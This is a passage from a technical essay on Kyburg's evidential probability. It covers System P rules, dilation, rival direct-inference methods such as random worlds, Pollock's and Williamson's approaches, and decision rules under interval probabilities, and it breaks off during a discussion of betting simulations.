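Logicians often compare nonmonotonic logics with System P, a set of six rules listed in *On proofs in System P*. For this comparison, a conclusion "follows" from some premises if its probability, given those premises as evidence, reaches the acceptance level. The weakened rules that Haenni and colleagues report come from *Conditionals and consequences* (Kyburg, Teng and Wheeler, 2007).

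| Rule of System P | In evidential probability |
|---|---|
| Every premise follows from itself | holds |
| Logically equivalent premises have the same conclusions | holds |
| Whatever a conclusion entails is also a conclusion | holds |
| If two conclusions follow, so does their conjunction | holds if one of them follows deductively |
| Adding a conclusion to the premises leaves the other conclusions standing | holds for conclusions that follow deductively |
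| If a conclusion follows in each of two cases, it follows from "one case or the other" | fails |

The fourth rule fails, as in the lottery, because two statements can each reach the acceptance level even if their conjunction does not.

The fifth rule, *cautious monotony*, can fail too. Suppose 90 out of 100 parts pass inspection, 90 last the year, and 80 do both. At a level of 0.9 we may conclude separately that a given part will pass and that it will last. But only 80 of the 90 parts that pass will last, or about 89%, so if we add "it passes" to the evidence, we can no longer conclude that it will last. The weakened version in the table avoids this failure but has little content, since anything that follows deductively from some premises also follows from a larger set.

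The failure of the last rule is more surprising, because reasoning by cases seems safe. Suppose that 100 parts are used outdoors and 100 were installed in winter. Sixty parts belong to both classes, and all of these last the year. The other 40 in each class fail.

| Class | Parts | Parts that last | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Winter | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Outdoors or winter | 140 | 60 | 43% |

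Most outdoor parts last, and so do most winter parts, but most parts in at least one of the two classes fail. The same 60 good parts count in each of the first two rows but only once in the third, where the bad parts from both classes add up.

A higher acceptance level doesn't remove the problem. If the two classes share 90 good parts and each has 10 bad ones of its own, 90% of each class last, but only 82% of the combined class do. If ten such classes share the same 90 good parts, only 90/190, or 47%, of the combined class last.

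Haenni and colleagues describe this reversal as similar to Simpson's paradox but distinct from it. In Simpson's paradox, one treatment can do better than another among men and among women but worse among all patients, because the two treatments went to men and women in different proportions. That reversal concerns a comparison between treatments, and the groups of patients don't overlap. In the example of the parts, the reversal happens because the two classes overlap. If no part belonged to both, the combined share would be a weighted average of the two separate shares and could not fall below both.

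One remedy is therefore to replace "or" in the rule with an exclusive "or," which excludes cases that belong to both classes. Exclusive "or" is associative, meaning that the grouping of three cases doesn't matter, although Haenni and colleagues claim otherwise. But they also point out that a chain of three exclusive "or"s is true when all three cases hold, so it doesn't mean "exactly one of these." The other remedy they mention is a weaker rule for the ordinary "or."

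These failures arise for anyone who accepts a conclusion when its probability is high enough, whether or not they use reference classes or intervals. Teng and Wheeler note that, by an argument from work by Igor Douven and Timothy Williamson, no coherent probabilistic account of acceptance can both satisfy System P and accept statements with a probability below 1. Kyburg's system is therefore no worse in this respect than a Bayesian system with an acceptance level.

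In *The Logic of Risky Knowledge*, Kyburg asked what general logic the accepted statements obey. He used a *modal logic*, which adds an operator to ordinary logic, and read the operator as "it is accepted that." Three principles hold:

- If two statements are logically equivalent, we accept both or neither.
- If we accept a conjunction, we accept each part of it.
- We accept every logical truth.

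The system lacks the principle that if we accept two statements, we accept their conjunction. Kyburg showed that this is the only difference between his accepted statements and a deductively closed set. If a set contains everything that follows from each of its members alone, it is closed under conjunction if and only if it contains everything that follows from its members together. He looked for further general principles that accepted statements obey and reported finding none.

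### Second-order evidential probability

The system treats everything in K as true while it calculates a probability, even though each statistic in K has some chance of being false. Haenni and colleagues propose a second calculation, which they call *second-order* evidential probability, to measure how much the answer depends on this assumption.

For each way the items of evidence could be true or false, they work out the interval that the rules would give. They score each combination by the share of the original interval that the new one covers, then average the scores, weighting each by the probability of its combination. Each statistic is true with a probability of at least 1 − δ, and the logical statements in K count as certain. They calculate the probability of a combination by multiplying the probabilities of its items, which assumes that errors in different items are independent.

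We can do this for the part without the winter figure. The original answer is [0.25, 0.30], and δ might be 0.05. If a statistic is false, we assume we have no useful figure for that class.

If the figure for the design is true, the answer stays the same and the score is 1. If that figure is false but the one for outdoor use is true, the answer widens to [0.10, 0.40] or [0.15, 0.40]. Both contain the original interval, so the score is again 1. The score is 0 only if the figures for the design and for outdoor use are both false and the supplier's figure is true, because the answer is then [0.10, 0.20]. Under independence, the probability of this is at most 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so the average score lies between 0.9975 and 1.

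Haenni and colleagues say that Kyburg would have opposed the independence assumption vigorously, which fits how often he objected to assumptions that the evidence doesn't supply. If the same careless inspector collected the figures for the design and for outdoor use, both may be wrong together. The probability of a score of 0 could then be as high as 0.05, and the average could be as low as 0.95. Haenni and colleagues reply that they need independence to make the computation manageable, but that the general idea doesn't depend on it.

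The scoring rule seems to me a more serious problem. An interval that contains the original one always gets the full score, however wide it is. If all four statistics on the part were false, the answer would be [0, 1], and the score would still be 1. The score can therefore be the same whether the answer survives the loss of evidence or becomes uninformative. It is also undefined when the original probability is a single number, as with the 0.9 for Petersen, because it divides by the width of the original interval, which is then zero.

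Teng and Wheeler measure the change differently, by averaging how far the two ends of the interval move. Losing the figure for the design moves the lower end from 0.25 to 0.10 and the upper end from 0.30 to 0.40, for an average of 0.125. Losing all the statistics gives (0.25 + 0.70)/2, or 0.475. This measure counts widening as a change, and it also works for single numbers.

They also criticize the method of changing items of evidence one at a time. K contains logical relations as well as statistics, so some combinations of true and false are impossible. For example, if we hold that our part has this design and that only this supplier makes the design, we can't also suppose that the part came from another supplier. Giving such combinations a probability of zero keeps them out of the average, but it prevents us from asking how much the answer depends on a logical statement.

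Teng and Wheeler instead remove a statement along with enough others that the rest no longer imply it. They adapt AGM, a standard theory of how to give up beliefs, to the modal logic of accepted statements. To stop believing that the part came from this supplier, we have to give up either the claim that it has this design or the claim that only this supplier makes the design. If we give up the claim that it has this design, only the figure for outdoor use still applies, and the probability of failure is [0.15, 0.40]. If we give up the claim about who makes the design, the probability remains [0.25, 0.30]. How robust the answer is therefore depends partly on which other beliefs we would rather keep.

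## Precise broad statistics or vague narrow ones: rival answers since 1990

Kyburg and Teng's rules use a precise statistic about a wide class even when a vaguer one exists for a narrower class, as long as the two don't conflict. This is why Petersen the Swede had a 0.9 probability of being a Protestant. Several later writers have looked for a better rule.

Wallmann's *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision* (2017) gives the example of Roland, a male Austrian aged 32. We know that 27.3% of male Austrians smoke, but only that between 20% and 50% of those aged 32 do. Kyburg's rules give Roland a 0.273 probability of smoking. Levi would use the narrower class and give the interval [0.2, 0.5]. A third option is to use both statistics to estimate the rate among men of Roland's age.

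### For and against the precise figure

Fahiem Bacchus, who had written *Against Conditionalization* with Kyburg, later helped develop a rival theory. But *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* (Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) defends Kyburg's preference for precise broad statistics over vague narrow ones in simple cases. Suppose that between 70% and 80% of birds chirp, that between 0% and 99% of magpies do, and that Tweety is a magpie. If the upper limit for magpies were 100%, we would ignore the magpie figures as uninformative. It would be strange if learning that at least 1% of magpies are silent forced us to replace [0.7, 0.8] with [0, 0.99], since nothing we know suggests that magpies chirp more or less often than other birds.

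The preference looks worse when the precise figure lies near the edge of the vague interval. Wallmann retells an example that Stone published in 1987. The Ace Urn Company fills its urns with balls, 51% of which are red. For its Taiwan Division, we know only that the share of red lies in [0.01, 0.52]. Someone is about to draw a ball from an urn made in Taiwan, and we win a good meal if we guess the ball's color. Kyburg's rules give red a probability of 0.51, so we should guess red, but Stone and Wallmann would guess black.

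Wallmann points out that such intervals usually come from samples, and that values near the middle fit the sample better than values near the ends. Kyburg's rules don't take this into account. If [0.01, 0.52] is a 95% confidence interval, about 27% of the sampled balls were red, and the 90% interval is roughly [0.05, 0.48]. The 90% interval conflicts with 0.51, so at that level Kyburg's rules would have us use the Taiwan figures and guess black. Kyburg could say that a guess about dinner doesn't need a 95% level. But it is still awkward that demanding *more* certainty about the Taiwan figures makes us ignore them.

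### Estimating the missing frequency

Thorn, in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, first asks why we should prefer narrow classes at all. His answer uses *scoring rules*, which measure how close a probability comes to the truth. Under a common one, a person who gives a statement probability v has an error of (1 − v)² if it is true and v² if it is false. If a share f of a class has some property, and we give every member the same probability v of having it, the average error is

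f(1 − v)² + (1 − f)v² = f(1 − f) + (v − f)².

The average error is smallest when the probability we assign, v, equals the frequency, f. If we learn that 35.7% of male Austrians aged 32 smoke but still give each of them a 0.273 probability of smoking, we add (0.084)², or about 0.007, to the average error.

Thorn proves the same result for every *proper* scoring rule, one under which forecasters expect their best score when they report their real probabilities. He compares only policies that give the same probability to people we can't tell apart. Some policy could do better by luck, but nobody could know in advance which one.

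He admits that the result depends on how we measure error. If we measure it as the distance between the probability and the truth, giving every 32-year-old a probability of 0 produces an average error of 0.357, while giving each 0.357 produces about 0.459. The result also requires a known frequency in the narrow class, which we lack for Roland.

Thorn therefore replaces the unknown frequency with an *expected frequency*, the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities. He gets these probabilities by direct inference about the narrow class itself. In his example, Company B has 100 soldiers, 25 of whom are noncommissioned officers. Bill belongs to its ten-member command unit, in which either 20% or 30% are such officers. The unit is one of the many possible groups of ten soldiers from the company. Thorn counts the groups that have two officers and those that have three:

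- two officers: C(25, 2) × C(75, 8)
- three officers: C(25, 3) × C(75, 7)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Groups with two officers make up about 52.6% of the total, so the expected frequency is 0.526 × 0.2 + 0.474 × 0.3, or about 0.247, and this becomes the probability that Bill is an officer. (Thorn gives 51.5% and 0.2485, which don't quite match his formula.)

If we know nothing about the command unit, Thorn averages the share of officers over all groups of ten in the company. This average is 25%, the same as the share in the whole company, so Bill's probability is 0.25. The method explains why we may apply the figures for a wide class to a subclass we know nothing about. It gives the narrow class a precise figure, so we no longer have to choose between precision and narrowness.

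### Arbitrary subsets and real classes

Wallmann shows that Thorn's method can give odd results. If the share of officers in the command unit is either 20% or 40%, the expected frequency is 0.267. Raising the 40% to 60% lowers the expected frequency to 0.216. Very few groups of ten from this company contain six officers, so the method almost rules out a 60% share.

Larger classes make the effect stronger. Suppose the company has 1,000 soldiers and the unit has 100, and we know only that between 20% and 40% of the unit are officers. The expected frequency is then 0.257, close to the company's 25%. Raising the upper limit from 40% to 100% makes no visible difference. In such cases, Thorn's method gives nearly the same answer as Kyburg's rules. For Stone's urns, the color we should guess under Thorn's method depends on the size of the order. If the Taiwan Division ordered 100 balls out of a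 very large total, the probability of red is about 0.48, so we should guess black. If it ordered 10,000, the probability is about 0.51, so we should guess red.

This happens because almost all large subsets of a class closely resemble it. But a command unit is not an arbitrary group of soldiers, and people usually choose reference classes that they think make a difference. Wallmann notes that smoking rates in the United States vary strongly with gender, age, education and poverty, which would be almost impossible if groups defined by these traits were like arbitrary subsets.

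He proposes using the distribution of frequencies across the subclasses that people actually use, which he calls a *natural distribution*, as a prior for the frequency in the narrow class. We then conditionalize on any sample we have from that class. The probability for the individual is the expected frequency after this update.

Suppose that smoking rates in such subclasses of male Austrians typically differ from 27.3% by about ten percentage points. A Beta prior with a = 5.46 and b = 14.54 has this average and spread. The table compares the results with Kyburg's at the 95% level.

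| Smokers in a sample of men aged 32 | Kyburg's rules | Wallmann's method with this prior |
|---|---|---|
| No sample | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| 8 of 16 | 0.273 | 0.37 |
| 80 of 160 | [0.42, 0.58] | 0.47 |

In the second row, the sample gives an interval of about [0.26, 0.75], which contains 0.273, so Kyburg's rules do not use the fact that half the men smoked. Wallmann's method uses it at once and gives it more weight as the sample grows. This is a clear improvement if the prior is right.

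The spread of ten points is only an assumption, and Wallmann leaves it to further research to find the real distribution. One could collect direct inferences that people have made and record how much the subclasses differed from the wider classes. But the result could depend on which inferences were collected, because subclasses of smokers may vary more than subclasses of voters, and subclasses by age more than subclasses by street address. Choosing which inferences to collect is therefore another reference class problem, though perhaps an easier one than the original.

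Bayesians who use frequencies in this way also need to know which further facts leave a probability unchanged. Wallmann and Hawthorne raised difficulties about this in 2018. *Admissibility and Bayesian direct inference* (2020) describes them as surprising defeaters for even mundane direct inferences. It finds that the difficulties persist in a rigorous theory of probabilities of probabilities, so informal talk about such probabilities cannot be their only source.

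### Dilation

A fact that seems to have nothing to do with a coin can change the probability that it landed heads. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, and let X be the statement that a certain sealed box contains a marble. The coin and the box have no influence on each other. We then learn from a reliable source that the coin landed heads if and only if X is true. If the probability of X was x, conditionalization changes the probability of heads from 1/2 to

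½x / (½x + ½(1 − x)) = x.

Someone who thought X was 90% likely must now give heads a probability of 0.9. An imprecise Bayesian who knows nothing about the box has probability functions for every value of x from 0 to 1, so their probability for heads widens from exactly 1/2 to the whole interval [0, 1].

If we had learned instead that the coin landed heads if and only if X is *false*, the new probability of heads would be 1 − x, and the range would again be [0, 1]. One of the two statements must be true, so the imprecise Bayesian knows beforehand that learning which one it is will replace a precise probability with this range. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) defines *dilation* as a loss of precision that occurs whatever one learns. Levi's example of Smith and the black ball had the same structure.

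*Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) gives a version with two coins, one fair and one with an unknown bias. Before the tosses, the probability that the results will match is 1/2. After the fair coin lands heads, the results match only if the other coin also lands heads, which has probability [0, 1]. The paper concludes that the first probability was too precise, the second is too imprecise, or both.

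Some writers are less troubled by dilation. *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* discusses it in a puzzle about prisoners and calls it arguably acceptable. In the usual form of the puzzle, two of three prisoners will die, and the first prisoner's chance of survival is 1/3. A jailer then truthfully names one of the other two who will die. If the first prisoner is the survivor, the jailer could name either of them, and the prisoner doesn't know how he would choose. Whichever name the prisoner hears, his chance of survival widens from 1/3 to the interval [0, 1/2]. He never knew how the jailer would choose, but this affects his chance of survival only once the jailer has named someone.

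The same explanation works for the coin. Before we learn how it is linked to the box, the probability of heads is the average of x and 1 − x, which is 1/2 for every x. After we learn the link, the probability is just one of the two, and we don't know its value. The arithmetic behind dilation is therefore correct, but dilation still leaves a bettor with less guidance than before.

Kyburg's rules keep 1/2 for heads because the other statistics, on boxes and on tosses that match the contents of a box, give only [0, 1]. They kept 0.9 for Smith's ball for the same reason. By the equivalence condition, X now also has a probability of 1/2, although it had [0, 1] before. Dempster's rule gives the same result.

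There is a good reason to keep 1/2 for the coin, but none to adopt it for the marble. Suppose there are 1,000 such boxes, each with its own toss, and 900 contain a marble, although we don't know this. About 500 of the coins will land heads. Someone who sells a ticket on each coin for 50 cents, paying $1 if it lands heads, will roughly break even, however the coins and boxes are linked. If they sell a ticket on each box at the same price, paying $1 if it contains a marble, they will lose $400.

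If we learn that the box contains a marble if and only if a die shows a six, Kyburg's rules give X a probability of 1/6. If we learn instead that it contains one if and only if the die does *not* show a six, they give 5/6. Yet the die has no connection with what is in the box. Kyburg can answer that real statistics about boxes would override these figures, as they would for Smith's urns. Without such statistics, Levi's complaint about a free lunch seems justified for X, though not for the coin.

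Thorn questions whether dilation is rational in some standard examples. In one from Bradley and Steele, ten black and ten white marbles are split between two urns, ten in each, and we don't know how many of each colour are in either urn. Someone draws a marble from one of the urns. Before we know which urn it came from, the probability that it is white is 1/2. An imprecise Bayesian may widen this to [0, 1] after learning that it came from the first urn. Thorn averages over all the ways to choose ten marbles out of twenty and gets 1/2 again. This answer is reasonable if we know nothing about how the urns were filled, but it treats the first urn's contents as an arbitrary subset of the marbles, which is the assumption Wallmann rejects.

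### Random worlds

Bacchus, Adam Grove, Joseph Halpern and Daphne Koller gave up the search for a reference class altogether. Their *random-worlds method* starts from a language with names and properties and a population of N individuals. A *world* is one complete way of assigning the properties and names to the individuals. The method has three steps:

1. Give every world the same weight.
2. Discard the worlds in which something we know is false.
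3. Take the share of the remaining worlds in which the statement is true, and find the value it approaches as N grows.

Statistics in this language are approximate, so "80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis" doesn't imply that the number of patients is a multiple of five. If we know only that a patient named Eric has jaundice, the method gives a probability of 0.8 that he has hepatitis.

Bacchus and colleagues prove that several of Kyburg's rules follow from this construction. Suppose each class lies inside the next, and one interval lies strictly inside all the others. Then, under some conditions on what else we know, the probability lies in that interval. Tweety's probability of chirping therefore lies in [0.7, 0.8]. But the method also uses statistics that Kyburg's rules would leave out. If 90% of birds chirp but only 20% of moody magpies do, a magpie whose mood we don't know has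 a probability of chirping somewhat below 0.9, because it may be moody.

Person 18 belongs to two conflicting classes, Quakers and Republicans. Suppose that 90 of 100 Quakers and 20 of 100 Republicans are pacifists, and that person 18 is the only member of both groups. If person 18 is a pacifist, the other 99 Quakers include 89 pacifists, and if not, they include 90. There are nine times as many ways to choose 89 pacifists from those 99 Quakers as to choose 90. The other 99 Republicans include 19 pacifists if person 18 is a pacifist and 20 if not, and there are only a quarter as many ways to choose 19 as to choose 20. The worlds in which person 18 is a pacifist therefore outnumber the rest by 9 to 4, so the probability that person 18 is a pacifist is 9/13, or about 0.69.

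Loui's product construction gave the same value. Bacchus and colleagues prove this result for any classes whose overlap is a negligible part of each. If we know nothing about the overlap, counting worlds leads to the distribution with the greatest *entropy*, roughly the most evenly spread one that fits the statistics. For these two percentages, that still gives about 0.69.

The drawback is that the result depends on the vocabulary. Suppose the language divides people who aren't pacifists into moderates and militarists. Each non-pacifist can now be either one, which doubles the relative number of worlds in which person 18 is a pacifist. The odds become 9 to 2 and the probability rises to 0.82, although nobody has learned anything about Quakers or Republicans. Carnap's probabilities had the same weakness, since they changed when he divided blue into dark and light.

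Giving every world equal weight also prevents learning from experience, which is why Carnap gave up equal weights for sequences of colors. The random-worlds method can use the statistic "about 90% of the balls are black" once it is in the knowledge base, but can't derive that statistic from a sample by counting equally weighted worlds. So the method needs something like Kyburg's rules for accepting statistics.

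### Pollock's expectable values

Pollock also relies on counting, but he uses it to estimate unknown general probabilities. His basic probabilities concern properties and cover their possible instances as well as their actual ones. Suppose we know a few of these probabilities and want another. In a very large population, almost every choice of classes that fits the known values gives nearly the same value for the unknown one. Pollock calls this the *expectable value* and holds that we may accept it unless we learn something that defeats it.

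If 7% of young male drivers in Maryland have an accident in a given year, the expectable rate for those with a girlfriend named Martha is also 7%. Pollock argues that people are already committed to this inference if they assume that two properties are independent when they see no connection between them.

He applies the same idea to conflicting classes. If the property has frequency r in one class, s in another and a in the whole population, its expectable frequency among things in both classes is

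Y(r, s : a) = rs(1 − a) / (a(1 − r − s) + rs).

The formula holds exactly under the two independence conditions from the example of soft red berries, but it lets the overall rate a, or *base rate*, differ from one half. Pollock imagines a disease that affects 10% of people and two tests, each of which raises a patient's probability of having it to 0.4. A patient who is positive on both has a probability of 0.8. If we ignored the base rate and used 0.5, the result would be only about 0.3, as if the second positive test counted against the disease. For person 18, the formula gives these results:

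| Share of pacifists in the whole population | Probability that person 18 is a pacifist |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.20 |

In the last row, Quakers are no more pacifist than anyone else, so only the figure for Republicans matters.

If we don't know the base rate, Pollock calculates an expectable base rate from r and s instead of assuming 0.5. For 0.9 and 0.2 it is about 0.504, which again gives person 18 a probability of about 0.69. This agrees with random worlds because both methods search for the arrangement that can come about in the most ways. Both also agree with the simple product formula, but this is partly luck, because one percentage is high and the other low, which puts the expectable base rate close to one half.

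Wallmann's objection to Thorn applies here too. Most classes in a large population are independent in the way the formula requires, but the classes we ask about are unusual. Two medical tests may react to the same antibody, in which case the second positive result adds little. Pollock would say that knowing this defeats the inference, but we often don't know it, and then his theory has us treat the tests as independent evidence.

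### The most equivocal value

Jon Williamson's *objective Bayesianism* can start from the intervals that Kyburg's rules provide. Haenni and colleagues, who include Williamson, describe the general idea that a person should choose a probability function satisfying the evidence's constraints but otherwise as equivocal as possible. For a single yes-or-no statement, this means choosing the value in the interval closest to 1/2. If the interval for person 18 is [0.2, 0.9], the probability is exactly 0.5.

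Wallmann explains that Williamson is being cautious and wants to keep the worst expected loss as small as possible. Suppose a sample gives a frequency estimate of 0.25, with a confidence interval of [0.1, 0.4]. Williamson's rule gives a probability of 0.4. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The worst case in this interval is then a frequency of 0.4, where the expected loss is about 0.67 for a probability of 0.4 and about 0.73 for a probability of 0.25. Pollock prefers to do well in the long run, and replies that "all cases are single cases" to people who care only about one decision.

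The rule always yields a number to act on, and it requires no assumption about how the two classes are related. But the number doesn't show how much evidence there is, since [0.2, 0.9], [0.49, 0.51] and [0, 1] all lead to 0.5. The rule also favors values near 1/2 even when the data support a different value. After 46 heads in 100 tosses, the 95% interval is [0.362, 0.558], and the rule gives 0.5. After 4,600 heads in 10,000, it gives 0.47, the upper end of the interval, although 0.46 fits the data better.

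Another example from Bacchus and colleagues is a harder test for all these methods. Fred has high cholesterol and smokes heavily. Heart disease develops in 15% of people with high cholesterol and 9% of heavy smokers. They complain that Kyburg's system gives Fred the interval [0, 1] for heart disease. That was true of the version they discuss, but the table uses his later cover rule.

| Method | Person 18: 90% and 20% | Fred: 15% and 9% |
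|---|---|---|
| Kyburg's cover | [0.2, 0.9] | [0.09, 0.15] |
| Random worlds, negligible overlap | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Pollock, base rate unknown | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| Williamson, from Kyburg's interval | 0.5 | 0.15 |

To tell whether high cholesterol or smoking raises Fred's risk, we need the rate of heart disease in the whole population as well as the two percentages. Most people would expect his risk to be higher than 15% because they already take both to be dangerous. Without the overall rate, random worlds and Pollock's method treat both figures as low and combine them into a probability lower than either. If the overall rate is 5%, Pollock's formula gives Fred a probability of about 0.25, and random worlds gives the same result once the rate is in the knowledge base. Kyburg's answer stays at [0.09, 0.15], because specificity sets the overall rate aside.

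## Deciding with interval probabilities, and tests by simulation

Williamson's rule turns an interval into a single number, so each option has a single expected value. Kyburg kept the interval, so the expected value of an option is also an interval.

Suppose the hungry agent with the red, soft berries gains 1 from eating good berries, loses 1 from eating bad ones, and gets 0 by declining. If the probability that the berries are good is p, the expected value of eating them is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. This rises with p, so we only need to calculate it at the two ends of the interval. The statistic for berries from the region, [0.70, 0.75], gives an expected value of [0.4, 0.5], which is entirely above 0, so the agent should eat. When the agent takes account of all four statistics, Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg's algorithm gives [0.35, 0.75]. The expected value is then [−0.3, 0.5], so eating may be better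 or worse than declining.

### Kyburg's rule and some alternatives

Kyburg's rule excludes an option only if its best expected value is lower than the worst expected value of some other option. Peden explains in *Confirmation, Decision, and Evidential Probability* (2017) that Kyburg discussed further rules for cases this one doesn't settle, but did not endorse any of them. The table applies his rule and four others to the berries.

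| Rule | How it works | Berries at [−0.3, 0.5] |
|---|---|---|
| Kyburg's rule | exclude an option if its best value is below another's worst | eat or decline |
| Maximin | choose the option with the best worst value | decline |
| Regret | choose the option that could fall short of the best choice by the least | eat: it could fall short by 0.3, declining by 0.5 |
| Hurwicz | give the worst value a weight γ and the best value 1 − γ, then choose the highest total | eat if γ is below 0.625 |
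| E-admissibility | allow an option if it is best for at least one probability in the interval | eat or decline |

Kyburg's rule and Levi's E-admissibility agree here but can differ. Suppose somebody offers the agent an extra 0.1 for eating the same berries. Eating them with the payment is better whatever p is, so E-admissibility excludes eating them for nothing. Kyburg's rule allows either, because the expected value is [−0.2, 0.6] with the payment and [−0.3, 0.5] without it, and these intervals overlap. The rule compares the intervals as if p could differ between the two options.

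### The Ellsberg urn

Daniel Ellsberg published a problem in 1961 that shows how much Kyburg's rule leaves open. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. People choose between a bet on red and a bet on black, and then between a bet on "not red" and a bet on "not black." Every winning bet pays £10.

Most people choose red and "not red." No single probability function can justify both choices. Anyone who thinks red more probable than black must give black a probability below 1/3. "Not black" then has a probability above 2/3, which makes it a better bet than "not red."

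| Bet | Evidential probability | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | £3.33 |
| Black | [0, 2/3] | [£0, £6.67] |
| Not red | 2/3 | £6.67 |
| Not black | [1/3, 1] | [£3.33, £10] |

Kyburg's rule excludes none of these bets, so it permits both the usual choices and their opposites. He suggested that people who make the usual choices are following maximin, which selects red and "not red." Someone who used the midpoints of the intervals would be indifferent between the bets in both choices.

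Peden objects that Kyburg doesn't explain when to use maximin, or whether a person may switch rules partway through a series of decisions. He also argues that maximin leads to absurd choices in other cases. Offered a certain £1.10 or a £1 ticket with a 99% chance of winning £1 billion, someone following maximin would take the £1.10. This is a fair objection to a rule that compares worst *outcomes*, but Kyburg's maximin compares worst *expected values*, and the ticket's expected value is about £990 million. The objection would apply to Kyburg if we knew only that the chance of winning was between 0 and 99%.

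### Peden's tie-breaker

Peden's alternative starts from what Kyburg called practical probabilities. A person picks a precise number inside each interval, so that the numbers together obey the probability calculus, and then maximizes expected value as usual. If two options tie, the person chooses the one whose winning condition has the narrower interval. Peden calls this tie-breaking rule the Principle of Lesser Uncertainty.

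If someone picks 1/3 for black, red and black tie, and so do "not red" and "not black." The intervals for red and "not red" have no width, while those for black and "not black" are 2/3 wide, so the tie-breaker selects the usual choices. In Peden's medical example, one treatment works for between 0 and 10% of patients, another works for between 4% and 6%, and nothing else separates them. Many people would prefer the second, and the principle explains why.

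The proposal makes this preference very weak. If the prize for black rises from £10 to £10.10, a person who has picked 1/3 for black no longer faces a tie and must switch to black. People who dislike betting on unknown proportions would presumably give up more than a few pence to avoid doing so. Peden intends the principle only as a tie-breaker, so it explains the usual choices only for people who happen to pick exactly 1/3.

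Peden also considers the objection that his principle violates the independence axiom of standard decision theory, which he takes to require that only a difference in expected value can justify a preference. He replies that every theory that permits the usual choices must give up some standard axiom. He answers the charge that the principle is ad hoc by saying that people already value decisions based on evidence over those based on speculation. He admits that the principle may create new paradoxes, and calls his answer very tentative.

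One of his tests comes from Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein. Before the draw, a person may buy a hedge that pays off if the ball is yellow. If it isn't yellow, the person learns this and then bets on red or black. Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that someone who has the usual preferences and sticks to earlier plans will bet on black after buying the hedge and on red otherwise, so money already spent affects the later choice. Peden argues that his theory avoids this, because the person bets on red either way. He reasons that the probability of red is still precise, while black could make up anything from none to two thirds of the urn.

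But Kyburg's rules give a different result. Once we know that the ball isn't yellow, it is black if and only if it is not red. By the equivalence condition, black now has the probability of "not red," which is 2/3. The statistics for non-yellow balls don't override this, because the share of black among them lies in [0, 2/3], which contains 2/3. The person should therefore bet on black, with or without the hedge. Past spending still makes no difference, but the person now strongly favors black without having learned anything about how many black balls there are. Levi objected to this "free lunch," which here determines how the person should bet.

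### A betting game with one coin

Simulations can show how much the choice of rule matters over many decisions, which arguments about single examples can't. *Making decisions with evidential probability and objective Bayesian calibration inductive logics* (Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis 2023) tests the rules this way. In each game, a player watches four tosses of a coin and may then bet on the fifth. The computer draws a price d at random between 0 and 1. The player can pay d for a ticket worth 1 if the coin lands heads, pay 1 − d for a ticket worth 1 if it lands tails, or abstain. The player remembers all the tosses from earlier games.

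Each test consisted of 1,000 games with one coin, and each setting had 1,000 tests. The coin's chance of heads was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. All players saw the same tosses and prices, and knew only that the tosses were independent and that the chance of heads stayed the same.

Nine players used confidence intervals as their probabilities, at significance levels of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.5, which correspond to acceptance levels of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.5. They differed only in their decision rules. Three followed the Hurwicz rule with different weights, and one followed Williamson's theory. Another used a rule from Ellsberg that weighs an option's worst expected value against its average. The tenth player was a Bayesian with a flat prior, for whom the probability of heads after h heads in n tosses is (h + 1)/(n + 2).

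For the interval players, the expected value of a ticket on heads is the probability of heads minus the price d, so all nine make the same bet when the price lies outside the interval. They differ only when the price lies inside it, where each player's definition determines what it does.

The scores in the table measure how closely a player's choices match those of someone who knows the coin's true frequency of heads. That person bets on heads whenever d is below the true frequency, so with a 90% coin they bet on heads in about 90% of games. A player loses points for abstaining, or if their shares of bets on heads and tails differ from that person's. The scores are out of 100 and are averaged over the five coins after 250 games. The abstentions are for the fair coin at the 0.99 level.

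| Player | When the price is inside the interval | Abstentions in 250 games | Score at 0.99 | Score at 0.95 | Score at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurwicz with γ = 0.25 or 0.5 | bets as if the midpoint were the probability | 0 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| E-admissibility | same bets as the players above | 0 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| Williamson | bets on the value nearest 1/2 | 0 | 96.9 | 97.6 | 99.1 |
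| Kyburg's rule | picks one of the three options at random | about a third of 35.1 random choices | 96.9 | 97.6 | 99.1 |
| Regret | abstains in the middle third | 11.8 | 96.9 | 97.6 | 99.1 |
| Hurwicz with γ = 0.75 | abstains in the middle half | 17.7 | 95.2 | 96.3 | 98.6 |
| Ellsberg's rule | abstains near the midpoint | 27.5 | 92.2 | 93.7 | 97.3 |
| Maximin | always abstains | 35.1 | 90.3 | 92.4 | 97.1 |

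The Bayesian scored 99.8. At the 0.5 level, the three best interval players matched the Bayesian on every coin. At the two higher levels, the Bayesian had a small but statistically significant advantage on every coin except the fair one.

Two of the results don't fit the definitions in the paper. If the price lies inside the interval, betting on heads is best for some probabilities, betting on tails is best for others, and all three options tie when the probability equals the price. E-admissibility then allows all three, so the player using it should have chosen at random, as the player with Kyburg's rule did, but the tables show no random choices for that player. We can trust the result for the two Hurwicz players, but it isn't evidence for E-admissibility as Levi defined it.

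The other problem is that, by the paper's formula, the player using Ellsberg's rule should abstain about 8 times in 250 games with the fair coin, but the recorded figure is 27.5. Swapping the formula's two weights gives the recorded figure, so the low scores for this rule are probably a mistake.

### Why the cautious players did worse

Radzvilas and colleagues attribute the results to the value of small samples. If the first four tosses all land heads, the Bayesian's probability of heads is 5/6, or about 0.83.

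| Acceptance level | Interval after four heads | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | [0.27, 1] | 0.63 |
| 0.95 | [0.40, 1] | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | [0.71, 1] | 0.85 |

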